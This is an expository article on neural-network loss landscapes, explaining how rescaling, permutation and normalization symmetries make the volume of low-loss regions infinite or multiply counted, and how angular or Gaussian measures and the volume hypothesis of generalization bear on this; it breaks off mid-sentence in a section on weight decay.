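# How weight symmetries make the volume of a neural network's low-loss region infinite or multiply counted

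## What the volume of a low-loss region is and how symmetries enter it

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. If a network has N weights, each setting of them is a point in an N-dimensional weight space, and each point defines a complete network. The loss is a function on weight space that measures how badly the network at a given point does on the training examples. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time.

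Modern networks have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights give low loss. Some of these settings also predict well on new examples, or generalize, and others do not. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, deliberately trained a house-number classifier to generalize badly by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 28.2% on the test set, while the same network with ordinary training got 97.1% on the test set. According to one family of explanations, ordinary training finds solutions that generalize because those solutions take up more of weight space. Testing this requires determining how much space a solution takes up, and symmetries of the weights make that hard.

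### The region and two ways to measure it

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights and computes f(x) = w2 w1 x. Suppose the correct output is always x and the loss is (w1 w2 − 1)². Weight space is a plane, and the solutions form the hyperbola w1 w2 = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard definition of the low-loss region around a minimum θ. For a margin ε > 0, it is the largest connected set that contains θ and on which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε. Many papers call this region a basin, though some use that word for all the points from which training converges to the minimum.

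For the two-weight network, set ε = s² with s between 0 and 1. The loss condition becomes |w1 w2 − 1| ≤ s (the boundary adds no area). The low-loss region around the solution (1, 1) is a strip along the positive branch of the hyperbola, between the curves w2 = (1 − s)/w1 and w2 = (1 + s)/w1. With s = 0.2, the strip covers w2 from 0.8 to 1.2 at w1 = 1, from 0.08 to 0.12 at w1 = 10, and from 8 to 12 at w1 = 0.1. It continues without end in both directions, approaching the horizontal axis as w1 grows and the vertical axis as w1 shrinks toward 0, but touching neither. A mirror-image strip along the negative branch also has low loss, but no low-loss path joins it to (1, 1), so it lies outside this region.

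The strip varies in width. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the minima near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as flat and those near the axes as sharp. The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but adding 0.05 to w2 changes the product w1w2 from 1 to 1.05 at the first point and from 1 to 1.5 at the second.

Because nobody can trace the boundary of such a region in a million dimensions, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random directions from each trained solution and followed each one until the loss passed 0.1. Their volume estimate is the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball times the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights and r is the distance travelled in each direction. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this procedure estimates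 the volume of a star-shaped set, the part of the region that straight lines from the solution reach without leaving it. This star-shaped local volume cannot exceed the volume of the whole region.

However, the part of a low-loss region that straight lines from a minimum can reach can be far smaller than the whole region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) works out the two-weight case exactly. The low-loss strip curves, so a straight line from (1, 1) that heads along it soon leaves it. For s = 0.2, the paper's formulas give a reachable part that extends from about w1 = 0.30 to about w1 = 2.67 and has an area of about 0.68, whereas the strip itself is infinitely long.

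Either set still needs a measure, meaning a rule that assigns sizes to sets. The ordinary measure, Lebesgue volume, counts equal-sized boxes of weights equally, however far they are from the origin. On a line, it gives the interval from 0 to 2 a size of 2 and the half-line from 0 upward an infinite size. The alternative is a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights, usually the Gaussian used to initialize them for training. Under a standard Gaussian, the same interval and half-line have sizes of about 0.48 and 0.5. No set can have a size above 1, but weights near the origin count for more. In large networks, these probabilities become extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of drawing weights that closely match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about one in 10^360,000,000.

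### Why anyone wants the number

The older motive is the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that allows the shortest complete record of model and data together. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied it to weights in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. If a weight works anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, a rough figure is enough, but if the loss jumps when the weight moves by a thousandth, the record needs several digits. They placed a box of acceptable weight settings around a solution and counted the bits as minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. Doubling the tolerance of every weight in a million-weight network therefore saves a million bits. Fewer bits mean a simpler network and, on this argument, less overfitting. They then trained networks to reduce the bit count along with the error. On a noisy task where no method can misclassify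 fewer than 9.27% of points, ten such networks came within 0.25 percentage points of the limit, while ten ordinary ones exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37. Their journal paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines its target as a "large connected region in weight space where the error remains approximately constant", and Dinh and colleagues based their definition on this wording. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) treats the argument as one of several partial explanations of generalization. Dinh and colleagues doubt the step from bits to flatness, because the Bayesian form of the argument counts bits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stays the same when the weights are rewritten in other coordinates, while flatness changes.

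The other motive is the volume hypothesis, which is that training finds solutions roughly in proportion to the volume they occupy, and that solutions that generalize occupy far more of it. The difference in volume is so large mainly because networks have so many weights. With a million weights, a region 10% wider in every direction has 10^41,393 times the volume. Huang and colleagues estimated that the good solutions on the house-number task have at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the bad ones. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the idea without gradients. They drew weights uniformly at random until a draw classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD.

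The volume hypothesis has more than one version. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define the "volume" of a set of weights as its probability under a prior conditioned on fitting the training data, so it is always finite. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, from a weaker one about whole regions, in which the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its prior measure. They think the strong version is false for real networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis by test error among weights that fit the training data, and note that Scherlis and Belrose, like Fan and colleagues, look at regions of low training loss instead.

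The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In 2024, Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that random guessing generalizes worse than SGD, whereas Yang and colleagues used much more data and found support for the hypothesis. To reconcile these results, Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical perfect-fitting setting of their base network got 28.5% of test images right, against 55.9% for SGD. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. The gap generally shrank with more data in their other networks too. But volume in such a network is a finite count of settings, so the experiment avoids the rescaling problem. For matrix factorization, a simplified model of a deep network, Alexander and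 colleagues proved that the generalization of random guessing degrades to chance as the layers get wider and, in the linear case, becomes perfect as the number of layers grows.

### Symmetries, groups and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged on every input. In the two-weight network, rescaling by 2, which doubles w1 and halves w2, is a symmetry. Symmetries form a group, which means that applying one after another gives a symmetry, doing nothing is a symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse. For example, rescaling by 2 and then by 3 is rescaling by 6, and rescaling by 1/2 undoes rescaling by 2. The orbit of a weight vector is the set of all weight vectors that the group's transformations can turn it into. Under positive rescaling, the orbit of (1, 1) is the set of all points (a, 1/a) with a > 0, which is the positive branch of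 the hyperbola w1w2 = 1.

Rescaling is a continuous symmetry because the factor a can change gradually. The orbit is a connected curve along which the loss stays constant. Multiplying both weights by −1 is a discrete symmetry, which takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1) with no intermediate transformations. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, is also discrete. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes continuous symmetries as enlarging a minimum into a connected set and discrete ones as replicating it.

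A layer's symmetries depend on the operations between its incoming and outgoing weights. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive a multiplies its output by a, and dividing its outgoing weights by a cancels the change. A tanh unit lacks this rescaling symmetry, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of both its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Batch normalization shifts and rescales a unit's signal to mean zero and variance one, which removes any positive factor in the incoming weights without a change to other weights, so the incoming weights are called scale-invariant.

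| Layer | Continuous symmetries | Discrete symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, h hidden units | Multiply the incoming weight matrix by any invertible h × h matrix and the outgoing one by its inverse | Reordering and sign flips, both special cases of the invertible matrices |
| ReLU | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a > 0, divide its outgoing weights by a | Reorder units |
| Tanh | None | Flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights; reorder units |
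| Normalized | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a > 0 | Reorder units |
| Attention | In each head, multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix; likewise for value and output | Reorder heads |

The attention row describes the original transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each attention head compares positions in a text through products of query and key vectors, so the query and key weights can change without effect if these products stay the same. Many newer models have less of this freedom because they use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position in the text. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows that only one scaling and one rotation per pair then leave the products unchanged. For a head with 128 coordinates,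 that leaves 128 free numbers instead of the original 16,384. Sharing keys among several heads reduces the freedom further, but rescaling is still possible. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives explicit rescalings of the query-key and value-output pairs in such models, and of the gated feedforward layers in Llama-style models. Large language models therefore have the same kind of continuous symmetry as the two-weight example.

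The table does not list every way that different weights can compute the same function. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report that reordering and sign flips account for every case under certain conditions. ReLU networks can have cases that the symmetries in the table don't explain. For example, the unit max(0, ax + b) outputs zero everywhere both at (a, b) = (0, 0) and at (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one into the other. So an orbit may be only part of the set of weights that share a function.

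### The two problems

Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum whose two weight matrices are both nonzero has a low-loss region of infinite Lebesgue volume, however small the margin. Volume then can't distinguish a good solution from a bad one, because both volumes are infinite. The volume can also be infinite for reasons other than symmetry. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels in their handwritten-digit data are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the loss.

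Symmetries can also cause one function to be counted many times. The strip around (−1, −1) contains the same functions as the strip around (1, 1), so adding up the space each function occupies across the plane counts both. Two copies are harmless, but reordering the neurons in a layer creates a number of copies that grows factorially with the layer's width. These copies distort a comparison between solutions only if the solutions have different numbers of them.

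## How ReLU rescaling makes every low-loss region infinite

The low-loss region around (1, 1) in the two-weight network extends infinitely along both axes and gets thinner farther out. An infinitely long shape can have a finite area if it thins quickly enough, so the region's infinite length doesn't prove that its area is infinite.

### The area of the two-weight strip

At w1 = x, the strip extends from w2 = (1 − s)/x to w2 = (1 + s)/x, so its height is 2s/x. Its area between x = a and x = b is

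∫ₐᵇ (2s/x) dx = 2s ln(b/a).

The logarithm grows without limit as b increases or as a shrinks toward 0, so the whole strip has infinite area. The area grows slowly, though. With s = 0.2, it is 0.92 between w1 = 1 and w1 = 10, and only 5.5 between w1 = 1 and w1 = 1,000,000. The area to the right of w1 = 1 doesn't reach 100 until w1 is past 10^108. If the height fell as 2s/x² instead, the total area to the right of w1 = 1 would be 0.4.

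The area is infinite because of the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 turns the piece between w1 = 1 and w1 = 10 into the piece between 10 and 100. The new piece is ten times as long and a tenth as high, so its area is also 0.92, as is the area of the piece between 100 and 1,000. A smaller margin shrinks every piece, but there are still infinitely many pieces of equal area. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) gives this loss, (w1 w2 − 1)², as the simplest network example of an infinite volume.

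Fan and colleagues integrate the same function to calculate the star-shaped local volume, but between finite limits. For s = 0.2, straight lines from (1, 1) reach the full height of the strip only between about w1 = 0.71 and w1 = 1.69.

### The proof for a hidden layer

Dinh and colleagues proved the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. The vector θ1 contains its n1 incoming weights, and θ2 contains its n2 outgoing weights. Neither vector may be all zeros, since the network would then output zero on every input.

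The proof relies on the positive homogeneity of ReLU: max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for every α > 0. (The equation fails for negative α. With α = −1 and z = 3, the left side is 0 and the right is −3.) The map T_α, which takes (θ1, θ2) to (αθ1, θ2/α), therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

T_α stretches n1 of the axes of weight space by a factor of α and shrinks the other n2 by the same factor, so it multiplies every volume by α^(n1 − n2), its Jacobian determinant.

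Because the loss varies continuously with the weights, some small box around the solution θ, with sides of length 2r, lies inside the low-loss region. Its volume, v = (2r)^(n1 + n2), is positive, though it may be tiny. Applying T_α to every point of the box gives a rescaled copy with the same losses. Changing α gradually from 1 moves each point of the box along its orbit at constant loss, so the connected low-loss region around θ contains the copies for every value of α.

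If n1 and n2 differ, the volume of a single copy, vα^(n1 − n2), can be made as large as one likes by increasing α if n1 is larger, or by shrinking α toward 0 if n2 is larger. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has n1 = 78,400 and n2 = 1,000. Multiplying its first layer by 1.01 and dividing its second by 1.01 multiplies the volume of the box by 1.01^77,400, or about 10^334.

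If n1 = n2, every copy has the same volume v, so the remaining step is to find infinitely many copies that do not overlap. Let m be the largest absolute value among the weights in θ1, and choose r smaller than m. Everywhere in the original box, the largest first-layer weight has a size between m − r and m + r. Dinh and colleagues set α = 2(m + r)/(m − r), which raises that size to at least 2(m + r) in the copy, so the copy does not overlap the original box. Repeating the map gives an endless sequence of separate boxes, whose total volume v + v + v + … is infinite.

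The two-weight network has n1 = n2 = 1. In the first box, both weights lie between 0.95 and 1.05, so m = 1, r = 0.05 and α is about 2.21. The second box covers w1 from 2.10 to 2.32 and w2 from 0.43 to 0.475. The third covers w1 from 4.64 to 5.13 and w2 from 0.19 to 0.21. Each box has an area of 0.01.

The proof requires only a continuous loss and two layers that are not all zeros, so θ does not have to be a minimum. A network with random, untrained weights therefore also has a region of infinite volume around it in which the loss stays within ε of the network's own loss.

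### Single units, deep networks and transformers

Dinh and colleagues rescale a whole layer by one factor, but the same box argument works when only one unit is rescaled, provided that unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) defines the rescaling separately for every hidden unit, so the digit classifier has 100 independent rescalings. According to *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022), the orbit of a typical weight vector has as many dimensions as the network has hidden units.

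Most networks also have biases, which are constants that units add to their weighted inputs. A unit's bias must be multiplied by α along with its incoming weights, because max(0, αz + αb) = α max(0, z + b). The bias therefore counts as one more incoming weight in the exponent. A unit with the same number of incoming and outgoing weights has a volume factor of 1 without a bias and α with one.

In a deeper network, one can multiply each layer's weight matrix by its own positive factor without changing the network's output, as long as the factors multiply to 1 and each hidden layer's biases are multiplied by the product of all the factors up to and including that layer's. With three layers and factors of 2, 3 and 1/6, the biases in the first hidden layer are multiplied by 2, those in the second by 6, and the output biases stay the same. Dinh and colleagues point out that the rescaling extends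 to any architecture that contains a ReLU network. It also works for convolutional layers and for variants of ReLU such as leaky ReLU and maxout.

In a linear network with n inputs, h hidden units and m outputs, an invertible h × h matrix g replaces the factor α. Let D be the absolute value of g's determinant. Applying g to the incoming matrix multiplies volume by D for each of its n columns, and applying the inverse of g to the outgoing matrix divides volume by D for each of its m rows. Together they multiply volume in weight space by D^(n − m).

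Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) calculated the dimension of these orbits in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*. It is h² for a typical weight vector when h is at most max(n, m). The digit classifier's orbit would have 10,000 dimensions if its hidden units were linear, compared with 100 for ReLU units.

However, a continuous symmetry doesn't always make the volume infinite. If g is a rotation, it keeps the sizes of the weight matrices fixed, so the orbit stays within a bounded part of weight space. Zhao, Walters and colleagues describe "radial" networks, whose activation function rescales a whole vector of hidden values according to its length. Rotations are symmetries of these networks, but they cannot make a region infinite on their own. The box argument needs transformations that can stretch some weights without limit, such as a g that multiplies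 one hidden coordinate by 10 and divides another by 10. This g has determinant 1, and applying it repeatedly moves the box ever farther from the origin.

The volume factors for several common cases follow from counting the weights on each side. In the table, M is the number of weights in one query or key matrix.

| Weights | Transformation | Volume factor |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit with p incoming weights, a bias and q outgoing weights | Incoming weights and bias times α, outgoing weights divided by α | α^(p + 1 − q) |
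| Two linear layers without biases, n inputs and m outputs | Incoming matrix times g, outgoing matrix times the inverse of g | D^(n − m) |
| Query and key matrices of one attention head | Key times c, query divided by c | 1 |
| One key matrix that k query heads share | Key times c, all k query matrices divided by c | c^(M(1 − k)) |
| One unit's "up" and "down" weights in a Llama-style feedforward layer | Up weights times c, down weights divided by c | 1 |

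An ordinary attention head has query and key matrices of the same shape, so its rescaled boxes all have equal volume, and their total volume is infinite because there are infinitely many of them. When several query heads share one key matrix, there are more query weights than key weights, so the volume of a single box can grow without limit as c shrinks toward 0.

The smaller symmetry that remains with rotary position embedding still makes the volume infinite. Rotating a pair of coordinates by a full turn returns it to its starting point, but the pair can be rescaled by any positive factor, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows.

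The rescaling in the feedforward row of the table doesn't require ReLU. In the Llama-style layer described in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, the network multiplies each unit's "up" value by the output of a separate gate. The up value is a linear function of its weights, so multiplying those weights by c and dividing the down weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged, whatever activation function the gate uses. The low-loss regions of Llama-style models are therefore infinite too.

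### What the theorem rules out

Dinh and colleagues conclude that if flatness means the Lebesgue volume of the low-loss region, all minima with nonzero layers are equally flat, so this volume cannot rank them.

Even if the volumes were finite, the definition could give the same volume to two networks that perform differently on new examples. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found low-loss curves joining independently trained networks. If the loss along such a curve stays within the chosen margin, both networks lie in the same connected region and therefore share its volume.

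The theorem doesn't apply to finite measures. Rescaling preserves a box's Lebesgue volume but not its probability under a Gaussian prior. Under a standard Gaussian, the three boxes in the two-weight example have probabilities of about 1 in 1,700, 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 80 million, and the sum over the whole infinite sequence of boxes is finite. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the star-shaped local volume is infinite, and in the two-weight case that volume is finite.

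The theorem shows that one way of measuring flatness gives the same answer for every solution, not that flat minima fail to generalize. The claim in the paper's title, that sharp minima can generalize, rests on separate results showing that rescaling can make curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function. Josz responds to these problems by defining flatness through the largest change in the loss within a small distance of a point, instead of through volume.

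There is some evidence that training uses very little of the infinite region. *Same Function, Different Gradients* calculated the rescaling factors that would balance the paired matrices in eight public transformer models, and all of them lay between 0.837 and 1.077. Zhao, Walters and colleagues found that gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, from common initializations, explores only a small part of the set of minima. The volume hypothesis is about where training ends up, so it may not need to count weights as remote as w1 = 10^108. Fan and colleagues suggest that a local volume may be more meaningful, because test loss can vary across a region where training loss is low. These seem reasonable grounds for measuring volume locally, but doing so means giving up the original definition and choosing how far from the solution to measure.

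### Infinite volume without a symmetry of the function

Removing every rescaling symmetry would still leave some regions infinite. One reason is that the loss depends only on the examples in the dataset, and some weights never affect the output on those examples.

*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, are zero in all 70,000 images. In the classifier with 100 hidden units, the 6,500 weights on those pixels are only multiplied by zeros, so they can take any value without changing the network's output on these images. Changing them is not a symmetry of the function, because it can change the output for an image with ink in one of those 65 places.

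Unused pixels also make the star-shaped local volume infinite, because changing a weight attached to an unused pixel moves the network along a straight line on which the loss never rises. These pixels were one reason Scherlis and Belrose replaced Lebesgue volume with a Gaussian measure. Deleting them would remove this source of infinite volume without affecting the loss on any image in the dataset.

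A hidden ReLU unit is inactive if its input is negative on every training example. It then outputs zero on all of them, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the training loss. Its incoming weights can also change as long as the input stays negative on all the examples. Some units are inactive on every possible input. This happens, for instance, when a unit in a later layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, because the ReLU units before it never output negative numbers. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* uses this case to show that, in a random network, such a unit has a probability of at least 1/2^(n + 1) of being inactive on every input, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. For n = 10 this bound is 1 in 2,048, but for n = 100 it is about 1 in 2.5 × 10^30, so in wide networks all-negative weights and biases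 alone produce almost no inactive units at initialization.

Trained language models contain inactive units, though the number depends on the architecture. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found more of them in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, and consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The paper suggests that the difference is due to SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that approaches zero for very negative inputs but doesn't stay at zero. Sparse activity doesn't imply inactive units. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with ReLU gates and a penalty on activity, and got more than 99% of the feedforward activations to be zero with little loss of performance. But a unit that is inactive on most words and active on a few still affects the loss, so its outgoing weights can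 be changed freely only if it is inactive on every word.

The loss function can also make the region infinite. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For a classifier with one weight w and two examples, x = 1 in the positive class and x = −1 in the negative class, the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). This falls toward zero as w grows but never reaches it. The loss is below 0.1 for every w above about 2.25, so the low-loss region is an infinite half-line. Raising w from 3 to 30 keeps the predicted classes the same but changes the function, since the probability of the correct class rises from 95% to almost exactly 100%.

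With more weights, the region becomes a widening cone. If a linear classifier gets every example right, so do all classifiers whose weights point in nearly the same direction, and making those weights larger reduces the loss further. The volume therefore diverges much faster than in the two-weight strip, and straight lines from the solution can reach this infinite volume. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the loss has no finite minimizer when a linear classifier can separate the classes, so there is no minimum to measure around, and weights that keep reducing the loss toward its limit must grow forever.

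In practice this growth is very slow. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that once a network fits its training data, the size of its weights grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time and L is the number of layers in a plain ReLU network without biases. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps doubles log t, so at this rate the weights of a linear classifier would double in size and those of a three-layer network would grow by about 26%. Volume measurements around a trained classifier are therefore centered on the point where training happened to stop.

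A low-loss region can also extend to infinity without having infinite volume. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in the loss landscapes of networks with smooth activation functions trained on regression tasks. Along such a channel, the incoming weights of two units become equal while their outgoing weights grow toward plus and minus infinity. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, and the channel becomes sharper as the weights grow.

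A rough count suggests that this sharpening keeps the volume of a channel finite if each unit has at least two incoming weights. If the outgoing weights have size A, a small difference between the two units' incoming weights changes the output in proportion to A, so each component of that difference has to stay within a range proportional to 1/A. With d incoming weights per unit, the channel's cross-section therefore shrinks like 1/A^d. The volume converges for d = 2 or more, but for d = 1 it diverges logarithmically, as the area of the two-weight strip does.

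## Normalized networks: low-loss cones and measurement on the sphere

In a network with normalization layers, the low-loss region widens with distance from the origin, as it does for a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy. But its infinite volume is easier to remove than the two-weight strip's, because it comes entirely from the length of the weight vector, which does not affect what the network computes.

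### From normalization to cones

Batch normalization cancels any positive factor applied to a unit's incoming weights. Suppose the unit's weighted inputs on the four examples of a batch are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Subtracting their mean, 4, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 2.24, gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 turns the inputs into 10, 30, 50 and 70, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 22.4, so the normalized values stay the same. The layer then multiplies these values by a trainable gain and adds a trainable bias. A negative factor would flip the signs of the normalized values, so the symmetry covers only positive factors.

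*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that weight normalization and layer normalization have the same effect. They differ in which weights must be scaled by the same factor.

| Method | Divides a unit's input by | Weights that share one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Its standard deviation over the batch | One unit's incoming weights |
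| Weight normalization | The length of the unit's weight vector | One unit's incoming weights |
| Layer normalization | The standard deviation across the layer's units on one example | The layer's whole weight matrix |

Layer normalization cancels a doubling of the whole weight matrix, but doubling only one unit's weights changes the output because that unit's input grows relative to the other units' inputs.

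If the loss is scale-invariant in a weight vector w, it has the same value at cw for every c > 0. The low-loss region is therefore a cone of rays from the origin. The cone excludes the origin itself, because at w = 0 the normalizer would divide zero by zero. Li and Arora (2019) point out in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that a scale-invariant loss cannot be defined there.

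*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva et al., 2022) uses the function x²/(x² + y²) as a minimal example. Its value is the squared sine of the angle between the vector (x, y) and the vertical axis, so the vector's length doesn't matter. The minima are all the points on the vertical axis except the origin. Since sin² 30° = 0.25, a margin of 0.25 makes the low-loss region around (0, 1) a wedge of infinite area that contains every vector within 30° of the upward direction.

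### Separating direction from length

Any nonzero weight vector in D dimensions has a length r and a direction u, which is a point on the unit sphere. A patch of directions covers r^(D−1) times as much area at radius r as it does at radius 1. If A is the area of the patch of low-loss directions on the unit sphere, the volume of the cone is

A × ∫₀^∞ r^(D−1) dr.

The first factor is finite because it cannot exceed the area of the whole sphere. The second is infinite and is the same for every cone. If the integral stops at a radius R, the second factor becomes R^D/D, so the cone's share of a ball of any radius equals its patch's share of the sphere. This share, called the angular fraction, is finite and can be used to rank solutions. For the wedge above, it is 60/360, or 1/6.

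Roburin, de Mont-Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Perspective on Learning with Normalization Layers*, show that treating each ray as a single point gives a space with the topology of a sphere. The topology does not determine how to measure areas on it. They measure with ordinary angles because units respond to their inputs through scalar products, which depend on angles. Giving equal areas equal weight is a natural choice for the same reason, though the topology does not require it.

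A real network has many scale-invariant groups of weights, one for each normalized unit or matrix, and each group has its own sphere. The low-loss region corresponds to a set of combinations of directions, one from each sphere, and its measure is the fraction of the product of the spheres that this set covers. Kodryan and colleagues point out that scaling all the groups by the same factor also leaves the network's output unchanged, so one can use a single large sphere instead. They prefer the single sphere for training, because separate spheres require either their own learning rates or a shared rate that constrains them too much.

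The low-loss region takes up the same fraction of the large sphere as of the product of the groups' own spheres, because a uniformly random point on the large sphere gives each group an independent, uniformly random direction. Suppose two units have two weights each, and the loss is low exactly when all four weights are positive. Both weights are positive on 1/4 of each unit's circle, so the low-loss fraction of the product is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The region where all four weights are positive also covers 1/16 of the sphere in four dimensions.

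An isotropic Gaussian prior, which has the same standard deviation in every direction, also gives this angular fraction, whatever that standard deviation is. Its density depends only on r, so the integral over r is the same in every direction and equals 1 after normalization. Networks often start with different standard deviations in different layers, which changes the result only if they differ within an invariant group. For example, directions between 0° and 45° make up 1/8 of the plane, but if the vertical weight has ten times the standard deviation of the horizontal one, their probability is 0.016.

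### From a quadrant to a thousand dimensions

A perceptron is a single unit that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of their weighted sum. Multiplying its weights by a positive number never changes the sign, so the perceptron is scale-invariant even without a normalization layer. Take a perceptron with two weights that must put the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the positive class. The first input requires w1 > 0 and the second requires w2 > 0, so the weights with zero error form one quadrant of the plane. The quadrant's area is infinite, but its angular fraction is 1/4, and every isotropic Gaussian centered at the origin gives it a probability of 1/4. Adding (1, −1) to the positive class also requires w1 > w2, which halves the fraction to 1/8.

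Fractions become extremely small in high dimensions. Let the loss be the squared sine of the angle to a fixed direction, as in the example with x and y, but with 1,000 weights. With a margin of 0.25, the low-loss region around that direction is again a cone with a half-angle of 30°. On the unit sphere it cuts out a round cap, whose share of the sphere is

∫₀^θ sin^(D−2)φ dφ / ∫₀^π sin^(D−2)φ dφ,

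with D = 1,000 and θ = 30°. The integrand in the numerator is largest at 30°, where it is about 0.5 to the power 998, while in the denominator it reaches 1 at 90°. The ratio is about 2.7 × 10^−303. In three dimensions, the same cap covers 6.7% of the sphere. Small differences in angle also matter enormously: with 1,000 weights, a cap of 31° is about 7 trillion times as large as one of 30°. Measuring on the sphere makes the volume finite, but an estimate of it still depends heavily on where exactly the boundary lies.

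Physicists used this measure long before the debate about flat minima. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner studied how many random patterns a perceptron can learn. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) describes the Gardner volume as the fraction of weight vectors on the sphere of radius √N that classify all the patterns correctly, where N is the number of weights. Each pattern rules out one hemisphere, so the perceptron's low-loss region is a single convex cone, and the Gardner volume is the fraction of the sphere it covers.

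If the labels are random, any given weight vector classifies each pattern correctly with probability 1/2, so the fraction of weight vectors that classify all p patterns correctly is 2^−p, averaged over sets of patterns. For 1,000 patterns this is about 10^−301. According to *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022), two randomly chosen solutions are usually uncorrelated when there are few patterns per weight, but they point in increasingly similar directions as that number rises. At the critical load, which is two patterns per weight in the standard case, the typical cone of solutions shrinks to nothing. Gardner derived her results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a general proof, but mathematicians later proved many of her results, according to *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013).

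### What weight decay does to a cone

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. In an ordinary ReLU network, the penalized loss can have a minimum at a finite, nonzero distance from the origin. It has no such minimum when the weights are scale-invariant, because shrinking them always lowers the penalty (halving them divides it by four) without changing the original loss.

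For example, take x²/(x² + y²) + 0.01(x² + y²). Its value is 0.01 at (0, 1) and 0.0001 at (0, 0.1), and it approaches zero as the vector shrinks toward the origin, where the function is undefined. The penalized loss therefore has no minimum to define a region around. The set of weights whose penalized loss is within some margin of zero still has a finite volume, but quadrupling the penalty coefficient would halve every length in the set and divide its volume by 2^D, while leaving its directions unchanged.

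Weight decay does change how fast the direction of the weights turns. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to the weight vector, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss, and its size is inversely proportional to the vector's length. Doubling the length therefore halves each step, and a step of a given size turns the longer vector through about half the angle, so the direction changes a quarter as fast. Van Laarhoven expressed this as an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ the length of w. Without decay, every perpendicular step lengthens the vector and lowers the effective rate. Decay shortens the vector, which keeps the rate up. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that this effect explains nearly all of the improvement in generalization that decay brings to networks with batch normalization.

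The two effects on length eventually balance. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated where this happens for several training algorithms, in a model where noise dominates the gradients. For AdamW, a common choice for language models, the weights turn at each step by an angle of about

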